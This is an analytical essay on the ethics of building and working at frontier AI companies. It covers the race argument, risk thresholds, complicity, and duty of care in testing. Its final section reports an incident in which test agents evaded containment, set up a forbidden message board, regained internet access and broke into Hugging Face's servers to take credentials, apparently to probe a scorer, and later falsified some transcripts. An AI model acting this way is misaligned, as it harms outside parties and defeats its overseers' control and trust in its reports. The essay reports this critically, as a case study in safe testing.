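In the first case, the company also has a good reply to the charge about consent. Each person's chance of dying has fallen, so everyone would have a reason to agree if asked. That makes the company's participation much easier to defend, but the 10 per cent risk still has to be justified. Five companies could each truthfully claim to have lowered the danger a little compared with their own absence, while together imposing a risk that none of them counted as its own.

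Companies already reason partly in this way. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their safety frameworks that they consider how much risk their models add to that of competitors' models. Anthropic has also used a more demanding measure. In February, it judged that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would be low even if every developer had models and practices like its own. Reporting both measures makes it harder for every company to leave the shared risk out of its assessments.

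### Which case is closer to the truth

Some history supports the claim that others would go ahead anyway. Anthropic had a working version of its Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. Critics can answer that Amodei had earlier helped lead OpenAI's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the models from which ChatGPT descended. His role affects who is responsible for the race, but not whether Anthropic could stop it by leaving now.

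There is also decent evidence that rivals copy Anthropic. It published the first responsible scaling policy in 2023, and within a year OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks of their own. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) considers the strategy deeply flawed but concedes that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. It is harder to say what would have happened without Anthropic, because governments were also pressing for such frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one.

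Anthropic's February report provides some of the best evidence for the second case. It lists several ways in which the company may speed up other developers. They can train their own models on Claude's answers, which Anthropic's terms forbid, or study Anthropic's models to learn how to improve their own. Anthropic's commercial success also attracts investment to the whole industry. Mowshowitz also thinks that companies push harder when they fall behind, and that Anthropic has a large effect of this kind on OpenAI.

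Anthropic concluded that it "isn't obvious" whether a faster AI race is more dangerous overall. It acknowledges that speed leaves less time to study models before they become dangerous and less time for governments to regulate them. But speed may also help democracies keep their lead over authoritarian states, and it may mean that advanced AI arrives while training methods are relatively safe and computer hardware is still scarce.

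A lead over rivals would help safety most if the company could use it to pause at a dangerous point while still ahead. CA23 predicts that Anthropic's lead will be shorter than a month, which is too short for much research. The example a leader sets also depends on what it does at the time. In August 2026 it was OpenAI that slowed the release of a model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities.

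The claim that Anthropic is careful also needs checking. According to Mowshowitz, the company disclosed in August that its biological-weapons filters had not covered traffic from one group of outside contractors for almost a year. The gap affected roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, and its rivals may have worse gaps that nobody knows about. But a failure on that scale weakens the assumption that Anthropic's presence makes frontier AI development safer.

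There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic has changed what rivals publish, but none available that it has raised or lowered the chance of catastrophe by even one percentage point. Better evidence would include burdensome safeguards that rivals adopted because Anthropic had, and launches they brought forward because of a new Claude model. The rivals' own records probably contain some of both.

### Limits in older industries

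In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set a limit of about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year on the risk an industry may impose on a member of the public. Even below that limit, operators must reduce the risk further unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. HSE considers a risk broadly acceptable only when it falls to around 1 in a million per year.

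A 10 per cent chance of extinction spread evenly over ten years would expose every person alive to a risk of death of about 1 per cent a year, roughly 100 times the ceiling of 1 in 10,000. To stay within the ceiling, the AI industry would have to reduce the total risk over the decade to about 1 in 1,000.

HSE also has a limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above once in 5,000 years. Engineers often extend limits like this by requiring an accident that kills ten times as many people to be ten times rarer. Extended to 8.2 billion deaths, the limit would be once in 820 billion years, a figure that is mainly evidence that the limit wasn't designed for human extinction.

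According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic treats 1 in 50 per decade as near the high end for the risk of a catastrophe involving novel chemical or biological weapons. Mowshowitz suspects that this is too low. It equals about 1 in 500 a year, ten times the frequency that HSE finds intolerable for an accident killing 50 people. The comparison is rough because the estimate covers attackers anywhere in the world, so only part of the risk would be due to AI, and only part of that to Anthropic.

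One objection to the comparison is that the numbers are of different kinds. Engineers can estimate a valve's failure rate from thousands of valves, but a researcher's 10 per cent for extinction is an informed opinion. That makes the precise ratio of 100 to 1 doubtful, but it is a poor reason to relax the limit, since a chemical company that could not estimate the danger of its plant would not get permission to build it.

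The objection about benefits is more serious. HSE's ceiling applies to risks imposed "in the wider interest of society", so it already allows for benefits of the kind that power stations and chemical plants provide. AI could bring larger benefits, such as helping to cure most diseases. Patients with a fatal illness sometimes accept a 10 per cent chance of dying in surgery, and they may be right to. But they accept that risk for themselves, whereas an AI company would be choosing for other people, including healthy ones.

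The race-to-the-top argument also depends on an allowance that safety regulators don't make. The operator of a chemical plant cannot exceed the limit on the grounds that a careless rival would otherwise build a worse plant, because the regulator can stop the rival too. No regulator has that power over frontier AI worldwide. The comparison is therefore a fair measure of what the public is being asked to bear, but less fair as a measure of what one company can do about it alone. It also strengthens the case for regulation. David Sacks, a technology investor, has complained that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, countered that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

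### What delay would cost

People who want to slow AI development have to account for the benefits lost to the delay. A patient who dies because a cure came later did not consent to that delay either. Many moral traditions treat failing to rescue someone as less serious than endangering them, but a government deciding for everybody would have to consider both harms.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one in ten of these deaths, each year of delay would mean around 6 million more deaths. One percentage point of extinction risk equals about 82 million expected deaths among people alive today, so a year's delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the risk by more than about 0.07 percentage points. Even if AI could prevent every death, a year's delay would still do so if it lowered the risk by 0.75 points. Counting future generations would favour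 caution even more.

The disagreement therefore depends less on the size of the benefits than on how much a year's delay would improve safety. If researchers used the year to solve problems that they now handle by trial and error, 0.07 points seems a modest target. If one company stopped and its rivals didn't, the delay might not improve safety at all, or might leave a less careful company in the lead. So a delay that binds all the leading developers is much easier to defend than a pause by one company.

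### Saunders's principles for a race

William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years, on teams preparing for systems more capable than people, and then resigned. Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, set out rules for anyone racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what a person can. He wanted rules that would limit the damage if the people following them turned out to be biased, misinformed or manipulated. In summary, there are eight:

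1. Get the broadest legitimate authority for a dangerous decision that circumstances allow.
2. Impose a significant risk on others only with overwhelming evidence that the benefits are greater.
3. Decide in advance when to leave the race, and how.
4. Find out how close rivals really are.
5. Compare the harm of a rival winning with the harm of racing.
6. Make a serious attempt at alternatives, such as negotiation.
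7. Keep power away from people and institutions that nobody can hold to account.
8. Notice when following these principles has become impossible. The safest response is then usually to leave.

Saunders defines a company as racing when it does something that would otherwise be bad for the world because it thinks the world is better off if it wins. A company can be racing even if its speed doesn't affect how fast others move. Amodei's argument is about raising standards more than winning, but it requires Anthropic to stay at the frontier, so in practice most of the principles apply.

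The idea for them came from a meeting held while OpenAI was drafting its Preparedness Framework. The first version did not rule out releasing a model at the "Critical" level of danger, and a senior executive asked, in effect, whether staff couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release such models. OpenAI adopted one, but the chief executive kept the final say. The question became practical in September 2026, when OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

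At a minimum, Saunders wants people without a conflict of interest to share authority over the decision. He would exclude both executives and people who have spent years making a system safe, because he doubts that the latter can think clearly about how it might fail. The Opus 4.6 decision did not meet this standard, because outsiders only gave advice.

Saunders also ranks the kinds of evidence a company might offer. Mathematical proof comes first, then a solid theory of how the technology works, then a safety case that scientists broadly accept, backed by tests. Arguments that no independent person has examined rank near the bottom, and "vibes", people's impressions after limited use, come last. The survey of 16 Anthropic employees was better evidence than vibes, since they used the model heavily and the company published the result, but it still recorded impressions.

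He thinks the benefits should be much larger than the costs, because the estimates may be wrong, and he suggests a factor of ten. In the worked example, where the possible gain and loss are equal, a company would have to be about 91 per cent sure that it was in the first case, and hardly anybody could honestly claim that on the available evidence.

A defender of Anthropic might say that this standard is too strict, because a company that was 90 per cent sure of making the world safer would have to stay out and leave the field to others. Saunders justifies the strictness by saying that he fears the harm from acting more than the harm from not acting when a failure would be permanent. That reasoning suits a test nobody needs to run, but it is less convincing if rivals will build the technology regardless, because staying out could then also end in extinction. The objection is strong, but only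 for a company that has checked its assumptions about its rivals, as the fourth principle requires.

Saunders's historical example shows how easily the evidence can look better than it is. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some scientists on the project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. A few people took that risk for the whole world without its knowledge. Saunders thought that even a 1 in 1,000 chance would probably have been too high, but wrote that calculations had settled the matter beyond reasonable doubt. A reader disputed this in a comment on the post, writing that the calculations were good but that the physicist Enrico Fermi and others kept rechecking them up to the day of the test.

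### Soares's duty to change the conditions

Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted under the name So8res (2026), he admitted that he had no confident answer to whether it is right to build a technology that threatens everyone because one can do it more safely than the competition. But he argued that anyone who does so takes on an even greater responsibility "to do everything in your power to *change the circumstances*".

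The duty follows from the companies' own defence. A company that says the race left it no choice is pleading necessity. Courts usually reject that plea from a defendant who had a reasonable alternative, and it would be odd to accept it from someone who was helping to prolong the emergency. Unlike an ordinary citizen, the head of a leading AI company has some power over the race, through what the company builds, what it tells the public and which laws it supports.

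Taken literally, a duty to do "everything in your power" is too demanding. Anthropic could spend all its money and political influence on one campaign for an international halt, fail, and have nothing left for the next opportunity. As CA23 acknowledges, commercial success is very useful for influencing policy, so a company that damaged its business might be less able to change anything. But a company could use the same reasoning to postpone every sacrifice until it is richer. A more reasonable duty would require serious, costly and public efforts that increase with the danger and with the company's profits.

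Anthropic's record on legislation is mixed by that standard. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill that would have created a Frontier Model Division to advise the state's Attorney General. Anthropic successfully argued for removing the division, saying its mandate was too vague. Saunders objected that the division could have represented the public in exactly these decisions, and that Anthropic could have tried to improve it. Anthropic judged the amended bill feasible to comply with, but the governor vetoed it. Anthropic then supported SB 53. In the October 2026 reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei wrote that the company had pushed for a stronger version than the one that passed, at a time when regulation was very unpopular.

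The duty calls for efforts such as supporting a law that binds every large developer, since that changes the conditions for rivals too. But SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, and a company could comply with it fully while racing as fast as before. The harder test will come when a government proposes a binding limit on how fast or how far all frontier developers may go. If a company opposed a workable limit because it would lose money or its lead, it could no longer say that the race left it no choice.

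## Working for a company whose course one thinks dangerous

An employee can plead necessity much as a company does, because somebody else will usually take the job. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a well-known example of this argument in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, and the family is under strain because his wife has to support him and their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older chemist replies that the work will continue regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who would probably advance the research faster.

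Utilitarians judge an action by its results, so they would tell George to accept the job. His family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams doubted that this was the right answer, let alone an obvious one.

### Replaceability, integrity and complicity

The older chemist is using the replaceability argument, the claim that doing a harmful job is acceptable if someone else would otherwise do it and cause at least as much harm. George knows who the other candidate is and how he would behave, but real applicants rarely know either. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, considers the argument weak for AI jobs. Its article *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) points out that companies try to hire the best candidate, so if the work is harmful, whoever gets the offer will probably do more harm than the runner-up.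 High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent, so an extra recruit may add to the total work done instead of displacing anyone.

Williams instead objected that each of us is "specially responsible for what he does", more than for what other people do. A utilitarian counts George's opposition to these weapons as one preference among many, which enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh. But that opposition may be one of the commitments George has built his life around. If he has to abandon it whenever somebody less scrupulous comes along, other people's plans determine what he does. Integrity, in this sense, is the connection between a person's deepest commitments and their actions.

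An appeal to integrity doesn't settle the question for AI safety staff, because someone committed to preventing a catastrophe may see joining a safety team as the best way to do that. Their situation also differs from George's, because a safety researcher hopes to do the job well, while George would help the world by being a less productive weapons researcher than his rival. George's closest counterpart at an AI company is a worried engineer who takes a job training larger models so that someone more enthusiastic doesn't get it.

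Even a useful job may involve complicity, which is moral responsibility for other people's wrongdoing that one knowingly contributes to. The philosopher Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people who intentionally take part in a collective harm are accountable for it "independently of the actual difference I make". *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a commentary on the book, illustrates this with the bombing of Dresden in 1945. One airman's absence would hardly have changed the number of deaths, but something would be wrong with an airman who didn't care about the deaths for that reason.

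If Kutz is right, a researcher still shares responsibility even if someone else could have done the job. It is less clear which collective project a safety researcher has joined. Someone helping to build frontier AI shares responsibility for the risk it creates, but someone trying to stop the company's models from killing people may be working against that risk. Most safety staff probably do both, since their tests are also a step towards releasing a product.

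Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, treated complicity as a matter of degree. A person can be complicit by knowingly contributing to a wrong, even without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a short summary of their framework, expresses the amount of blame as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness of the wrong × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

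A bank teller who hands over money at gunpoint isn't responsible for the robbery, so their blame is zero. Safety researchers usually score high on responsibility, because they took the job freely and understand the dangers. They may score close to zero on shared purpose if they dislike the AI race. Their blame then depends on how bad the wrong is, multiplied by how much they contribute to it. Someone who contributes a thousandth of a wrong a million times worse than a fraud scores higher than someone who commits the fraud alone. Nobody can measure these quantities for an AI company, but the formula shows why being one employee among thousands is a poor excuse when the possible harm is extinction.

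Lepora and Goodin also argue that contributing to a wrong can be right if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. A review of their book, *On Complicity and Compromise*, gives the standard example of Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the Nazi war effort while protecting Jews from the Holocaust. AI safety staff have a harder case to make because, unlike Schindler, they can't name the people they are protecting.

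### The argument for joining a safety team

A more complete argument for taking a safety job has four premises:

1. The work reduces the risk of a catastrophe.
2. People can do it best inside the company.
3. This person would do it better than whoever would otherwise get the job.
4. The reduction in risk outweighs the help the person gives the company in building dangerous systems.

Some work is clearly meant to reduce risk, such as studying whether a model only pretends to accept its training. It is harder to tell whether the work succeeds, because a study can expose a problem that nobody then solves.

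Safety researchers at the companies have access to unreleased models, far more computing power and skilled colleagues. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, added in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* (2026) that a safety idea does little good until somebody works out how to put it into the product. But he credited Redwood Research, a nonprofit, with helping to pioneer AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to get around its safeguards. Being inside a company probably helps most with work on its newest models and least with theory or with methods that researchers can test on public models.

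Applicants can overestimate what they would add. Suppose a new employee would reduce risk by 10 units but increase it by 4 through helping the company, for a net gain of 6. The runner-up would have reduced it by 8 and increased it by 3, for a net gain of 5. Hiring the first person improves the company's effect by only 1 unit. If that person could have achieved 3 units at a nonprofit, taking the job makes the world worse unless the runner-up does work worth at least 2 units elsewhere.

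But if the company would have hired both of them, the new employee adds the full 6 units, twice what they could have achieved outside. A shortage of talent therefore strengthens the case for taking a useful job and weakens the excuse for taking a harmful one. 80,000 Hours reports that many safety roles are hard to fill because they demand so much skill and experience. An applicant could reasonably ask the hiring manager, "What will the team do if I decline?"

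### Carlsmith's decision

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic even though he agreed with much of the case against the frontier companies. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, from November 2025, explains why he was leaving a grant-making organisation after almost seven years. He put the chance that AI will destroy humanity's future at 10 per cent or more. He thought that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

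Carlsmith's new job was to help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's model, Claude, should think and behave. He acknowledged the important objection that most of the danger may come from models that disobey such a document, however good it is. He still thought the work was worth trying, partly because a model that faithfully followed badly chosen instructions could be dangerous too.

He believed that Anthropic did more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. He thought the AI industry would be worse without the company, but warned that this comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. In another footnote he wrote that he was wary of counting on the company to do good things that would seriously damage its business. This is a large reservation, because those things would include stopping at a dangerous moment.

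Carlsmith cared more about whether his own work at Anthropic would do good than about whether the company is harmful overall, a question he did not regard as "a decisive crux". He knew people working on safety at institutions he considered more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and he thought they were right to be there.

In a footnote, Carlsmith considered whether working for such a company is morally allowed. He wrote that new employees should expect by default to strengthen whatever their institution is already doing, so joining a harmful one will usually do harm, though a particular job can be an exception. But a job with good consequences might still break a moral rule, such as one against taking part in wrongdoing. He also raised the possibility that people who reason alike make the same choice, in which case each should perhaps follow the policy that would be best for the whole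 group. He didn't try to resolve either problem, and relied on a fairly strong intuition that at least some of the people he knows at AI companies are acting rightly.

This is the weakest part of Carlsmith's case, since people tend to judge their friends and colleagues generously. Lepora and Goodin's view would support him better, because it allows a contribution to be wrong in itself but right overall. But he would also have to show that he could not do the same good another way, and he chose not to explain how he compared the job with his alternatives.

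He was more specific about how the job might affect him and others:

- **Concentration of talent.** Anthropic already employs many of the people who worry most about AI. Hiring more of them could encourage groupthink and make the field reluctant to criticise the company. Carlsmith thought his particular job was better at Anthropic than elsewhere, and otherwise accepted that he was adding to the problem.
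- **Limits on speech.** Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there. He may write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He expected informal pressure as well, and wrote that losing the ability to publish as he wished would be a strong reason to leave.
- **Distorted views.** He had published his main opinions before he joined, which makes any later drift easier to notice. He planned to stay in touch with people who disagree with the company, but would not promise to keep his views unchanged, because his colleagues might turn out to be right.
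- **Money.** He intended to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave, and could accept a fall in the value of his Anthropic shares.
- **Implied endorsement.** He listed several disagreements with Anthropic so that people would not take his move as approval of everything it does. He also admitted that he felt more comfortable there than he would at some of its competitors.

These precautions are probably better than those most applicants would take, and outsiders can check some of them. If Carlsmith stops publishing on the dangers of AI, for example, people will notice. The last precaution is probably the least effective, because far more people will hear that he joined Anthropic than will read his reservations.

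One reader commented that Carlsmith's post seemed to fully justify *not* taking the job, and that he could do more good by campaigning for an international treaty. Carlsmith had already partly answered this. He supports restraining AI development, but thinks somebody also has to learn how to make the systems safe, because a pause is meant to give time for that work.

### The argument against joining

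Joe Rogero works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that Soares leads. When engineers ask whether to work at a frontier company, Rogero always answers "No" (*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, 2025). Rogero mainly objects that most safety work there "enables or excuses continued scaling" without solving the hard problems.

The best evidence that safety research enables scaling is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made models easier to control and chatbots much easier to sell. Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024) makes a similar point about tools for inspecting models, which can help engineers build more useful products. 80,000 Hours accepts that human feedback arguably sped up the field, but guesses that much alignment research, which tries to make models do what people intend, still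 reduces risk overall. A model that does what its users want will nearly always be worth more to a company. Commercial value is therefore a real drawback of safety research, but it can't by itself show that the research was a mistake.

Ellen also accused the companies of safetywashing, which means presenting ordinary product or capability work, or publicity, as progress on safety. In this account, companies can use even sincere research as publicity, to seem safety-conscious, avoid stricter regulation, and attract idealistic people who then make their models more capable. Research on human extinction seems an expensive way to impress ordinary customers, many of whom find the subject strange. It is more likely to impress talented researchers who already worry about AI. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing jobs to try out for other roles, which gives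 some support to the charge about recruitment.

A job can also change after a person accepts it. Ellen repeated a rumour that Google managers had made safety researchers at DeepMind spend some of their time preparing products, but could not confirm it. The rumour deserves little weight, but any employer can reassign staff.

Defenders of joining often hope to influence the company from within. Rogero doubts that a new recruit could do much against its commercial incentives, and notes that many of OpenAI's safety-focused staff left. According to 80,000 Hours, several senior members of one OpenAI safety team resigned in spring 2024, citing a lack of support. The company had publicly promised 20 per cent of its computing power for their work, but they reportedly did not receive it. If senior staff could not secure resources they had been promised, a junior researcher should not expect to redirect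 the company's strategy.

There is some evidence, however, that staff can win concessions. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* (2026) reports that OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments from it. Persuading a company to stop training a model is harder than changing its political conduct.

Ellen also objected to treating the choice as purely individual. A company can easily replace one researcher who turns it down. It would have more trouble if 80,000 Hours and similar groups stopped recommending these jobs and a whole community refused them. Davis similarly argued that engineers can resist an employer much better together than alone. So each person could have a good reason to join even if they would all do better to refuse together.

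A boycott that persuaded only the people who worry most would be riskier, because the companies might carry on with staff who worried less. Todd finds that prospect frightening and would like some safety-minded people at every leading company. Rogero later moved slightly toward this view, agreeing that a few competent insiders might be useful if the companies became more secretive, but still doubted that Anthropic needed another.

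### Are AI staff like tobacco workers?

Some critics condemn the people as well as the work. In an online exchange, Drake Thomas, an AI industry insider, argued that taking a job at an AI company is less of a character failure than working for a tobacco company, even though AI could do much more damage. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller called this special pleading. Tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, and Miller said superintelligent AI could kill 8 billion. He thought people judged tobacco workers more harshly because of decades of stigma, which the AI industry had so far escaped. He also thought AI staff had less excuse than most workers, since they had usually heard the arguments about extinction and their own chief executives had acknowledged the danger.

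Thomas conceded that a typical AI job probably has worse expected consequences than a tobacco job, and that someone who shared all of Miller's beliefs but took an AI job anyway would show worse character. But Thomas pointed out that many AI staff do not share those beliefs. Thomas considered ignoring the arguments a real fault, but one that most people would commit in the same position. Another participant replied that most people never seek a job with so much power over others, and that those who do have a greater duty to use it well.

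Miller is more convincing about the harm and Thomas about character, because a person's beliefs affect how much their conduct reveals about them. But Thomas's defence does not help a safety researcher who agrees that AI might kill everyone. That person has to argue that their own job reduces the danger, which Miller allowed might be true of a few AI workers.

Cigarette companies sold filtered and "light" cigarettes that reassured smokers without making smoking much safer. Safety work at an AI company could likewise increase the harm if it only makes people feel safer, so safety researchers there need some evidence that their work makes the models safer.

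Miller wanted the public to stigmatise people who work in the AI industry. This might discourage some recruits, but shame works best on people who already have doubts. Unless critics distinguished between jobs, the stigma could drive away safety staff before it affected anyone else.

### How the argument changes with the job

The 80,000 Hours guide sums up its recommendation as "it's complicated", and its advice depends mainly on the role. It suggests considering jobs in safety research, information security, internal safety policy and some kinds of governance. It recommends avoiding most other jobs unless the applicant trusts the company's leaders enough to want the whole company to succeed. 80,000 Hours last revised the guide substantially in August 2024, so parts of its description of the companies are out of date.

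Jobs training larger models are the hardest to defend. 80,000 Hours believes that increasing the scale of models probably does the most to bring dangerous systems closer. If so, the first premise of the argument for a safety job is false for these jobs, and the only remaining defense is George's argument that someone keener would do the work instead. Rogero observed that it would be uncomfortable if humanity's future depended on someone not being too good at their job.

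A few people defend such jobs as preparation for safety work. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours reasoned that one more researcher would add only about a six-thousandth to the field, since about 6,000 authors attended a leading AI conference in 2021. But a frontier company's core training team is much smaller, and a skilled recruit could make a larger difference there. In the discussion of Ellen's post, another commenter argued that capability researchers who worry about safety may learn more about a company's plans than its safety staff do, and that colleagues may take their warnings more seriously. That is plausible, but it justifies the job only if they give the warnings and the company acts on them.

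Building filters against misuse is much easier to justify. Only the company can install them on its own service, and they can start preventing harm on the day a model is released. A filter that works is almost entirely a gain if the company would have released the model anyway. But if the company would otherwise have held the model back, the filter makes the release possible, and its builder shares responsibility for any misuse it fails to stop. This second case is realistic, since Anthropic delayed the general release of Mythos Preview and later launched Fable 5 with filters.

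Alignment research varies the most in how much it improves safety. A method that makes a chatbot more helpful may do more for the company's revenue than for safety, whereas a reliable test for deception could give the company a reason to stop a release. Publication matters too, because other developers can use a published result. Rogero warned that a company could contractually prevent researchers from taking an important discovery elsewhere. An applicant should find out who decides what the team may publish and how often permission has been refused.

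Whether a policy job is justified depends largely on which policies the company wants. Staff who write its internal safety rules can influence decisions that no outsider sees. Those who lobby governments may win useful laws, but they also help the company shape the rules for itself and its competitors. 80,000 Hours thinks governance staff often do useful work despite this conflict. The argument for joining fails for a lobbyist who privately favours strict limits but whose job is to argue for weak ones, however well they do the job.

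Security staff perhaps have the strongest case for working at a company whose course they think dangerous. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful models from theft is beneficial regardless of how responsible the company is, because a thief would probably be less careful.

Todd also cautioned applicants to be suspicious of a conclusion that suits them, remarking that it is very convenient to discover that the most useful job is at a famous, fast-growing company that pays extremely well. He advised people to have a concrete strategy and to judge companies by their decisions in hard cases rather than by friendly impressions.

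### When to leave

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the atomic bomb project during the Second World War because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. He thought the Allies needed one only to deter Germany from using its own. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Rotblat was shocked, but he stayed. When it became clear late that year that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

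Holdren, in *Retrospective* (2005), called Joseph Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. But even Rotblat stayed longer than his own reasoning justified. The biography *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him as saying he had seen from the beginning that his presence was not really justified, but carried on because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut.

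Other scientists had also joined because of Germany, and Rotblat asked why they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these scientists meant to debate the bomb's use after the first test. Some preferred to wait until the war with Japan was over, because the bomb might save American lives. Others feared for their careers. He believed that most of the scientists on the project had no moral scruples about it and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

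An AI researcher can postpone the decision in the same way, first until the next model is finished and then until its safeguards are ready. Rotblat had the advantage that his reason for joining would no longer hold if Germany turned out not to be building a bomb. The belief that somebody else will build dangerous AI may always hold, because there will nearly always be another company or country in the race.

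A person who joins should therefore base the decision on claims that could turn out to be false, and write them down at the start. Todd recommends making written commitments to friends who are willing to be blunt, because people's standards tend to slip gradually. Saunders's principles for companies in a race include the same idea of deciding in advance when to leave. For a safety researcher, reasonable conditions might include these:

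- For six months, most of my time has gone into making products more capable or more attractive.
- After two years, I cannot name a safeguard, training method or release decision that my work changed.
- The company has stopped me from telling the responsible people about a serious danger, or from publishing my views on AI as we agreed.
- The company has opposed a workable law that would bind its rivals as well.
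- I could now do the same work equally well outside.

The exact periods matter less than choosing them before the researcher has friends, a salary and an unfinished project to protect. Not every condition should lead to an immediate resignation. A person may have the most influence when the company is behaving badly, and leaving in the middle of a dangerous test could make things worse. But the commitment will be easy to escape if the researcher alone decides on exceptions. Rotblat admitted 40 years later that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose. A stricter rule would be to leave within a few months of meeting a condition unless two people outside the company, chosen in advance, agree that there is a good reason to stay.

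## Care in testing and in research that can itself do harm

A safety researcher with good reasons for taking the job can still hurt somebody while doing it. To find out whether a model can break into computers, researchers have to let it try, and a test environment that looks sealed may have a flaw that exposes people who never agreed to take part.

Researchers therefore owe those people a duty of care, the obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming people one's work may affect. For someone who tests dangerous systems, it has four parts:

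1. Work out in advance whom the test could harm.
2. Contain the test, so that a single failure does not reach those people.
3. Stop when containment fails, and find out why before starting again.
4. Tell the people affected promptly.

Courts have long had to decide how much precaution is reasonable. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand considered the case of a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was away. He reasoned that an owner is at fault for omitting a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss the accident would cause.

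OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Suppose a batch of hacking tests uses $1 million of computing, so monitoring costs $200,000, and a break-in at another company would cause $20 million in damage. Monitoring is then worth the money if it lowers the chance of a break-in by more than one percentage point. The dollar figures are illustrative, but a tester would need a good reason to leave the monitors off.

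### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. The models worked as agents, which means that they used software tools to carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. Each agent was supposed to work offline and alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives this sequence of events:

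| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload a shared internal service; security staff open an incident and later rebuild the service |
| 8 July | With the tests running again, agents set up a new message board and regain internet access |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers and take credentials |
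| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to begin stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, notifies Hugging Face and discloses its role |

OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

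METR concluded that the agents behind the attack mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the scoring software worked, although early accounts described the attack as a theft of test answers. According to OpenAI, most of the agents already had the answers but expected the scorer to check how they had found them, as the published version of ExploitGym does. OpenAI's own version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

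Many of the exercises may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of them, and those made up 93 per cent of the exercises agents discussed on the board. Some agents wrote that the attack was clearly unethical and refused to join.

METR's figures for the scale of the attack come from message logs and are fairly reliable. Its account of the motive is less certain because it relies on the models' written reasoning. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. About 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents under investigation. OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which left out the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network.

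### Whether OpenAI took reasonable care

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In the suit, he calls OpenAI a "public nuisance", a legal term for a threat to the community as a whole. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the alleged practices.

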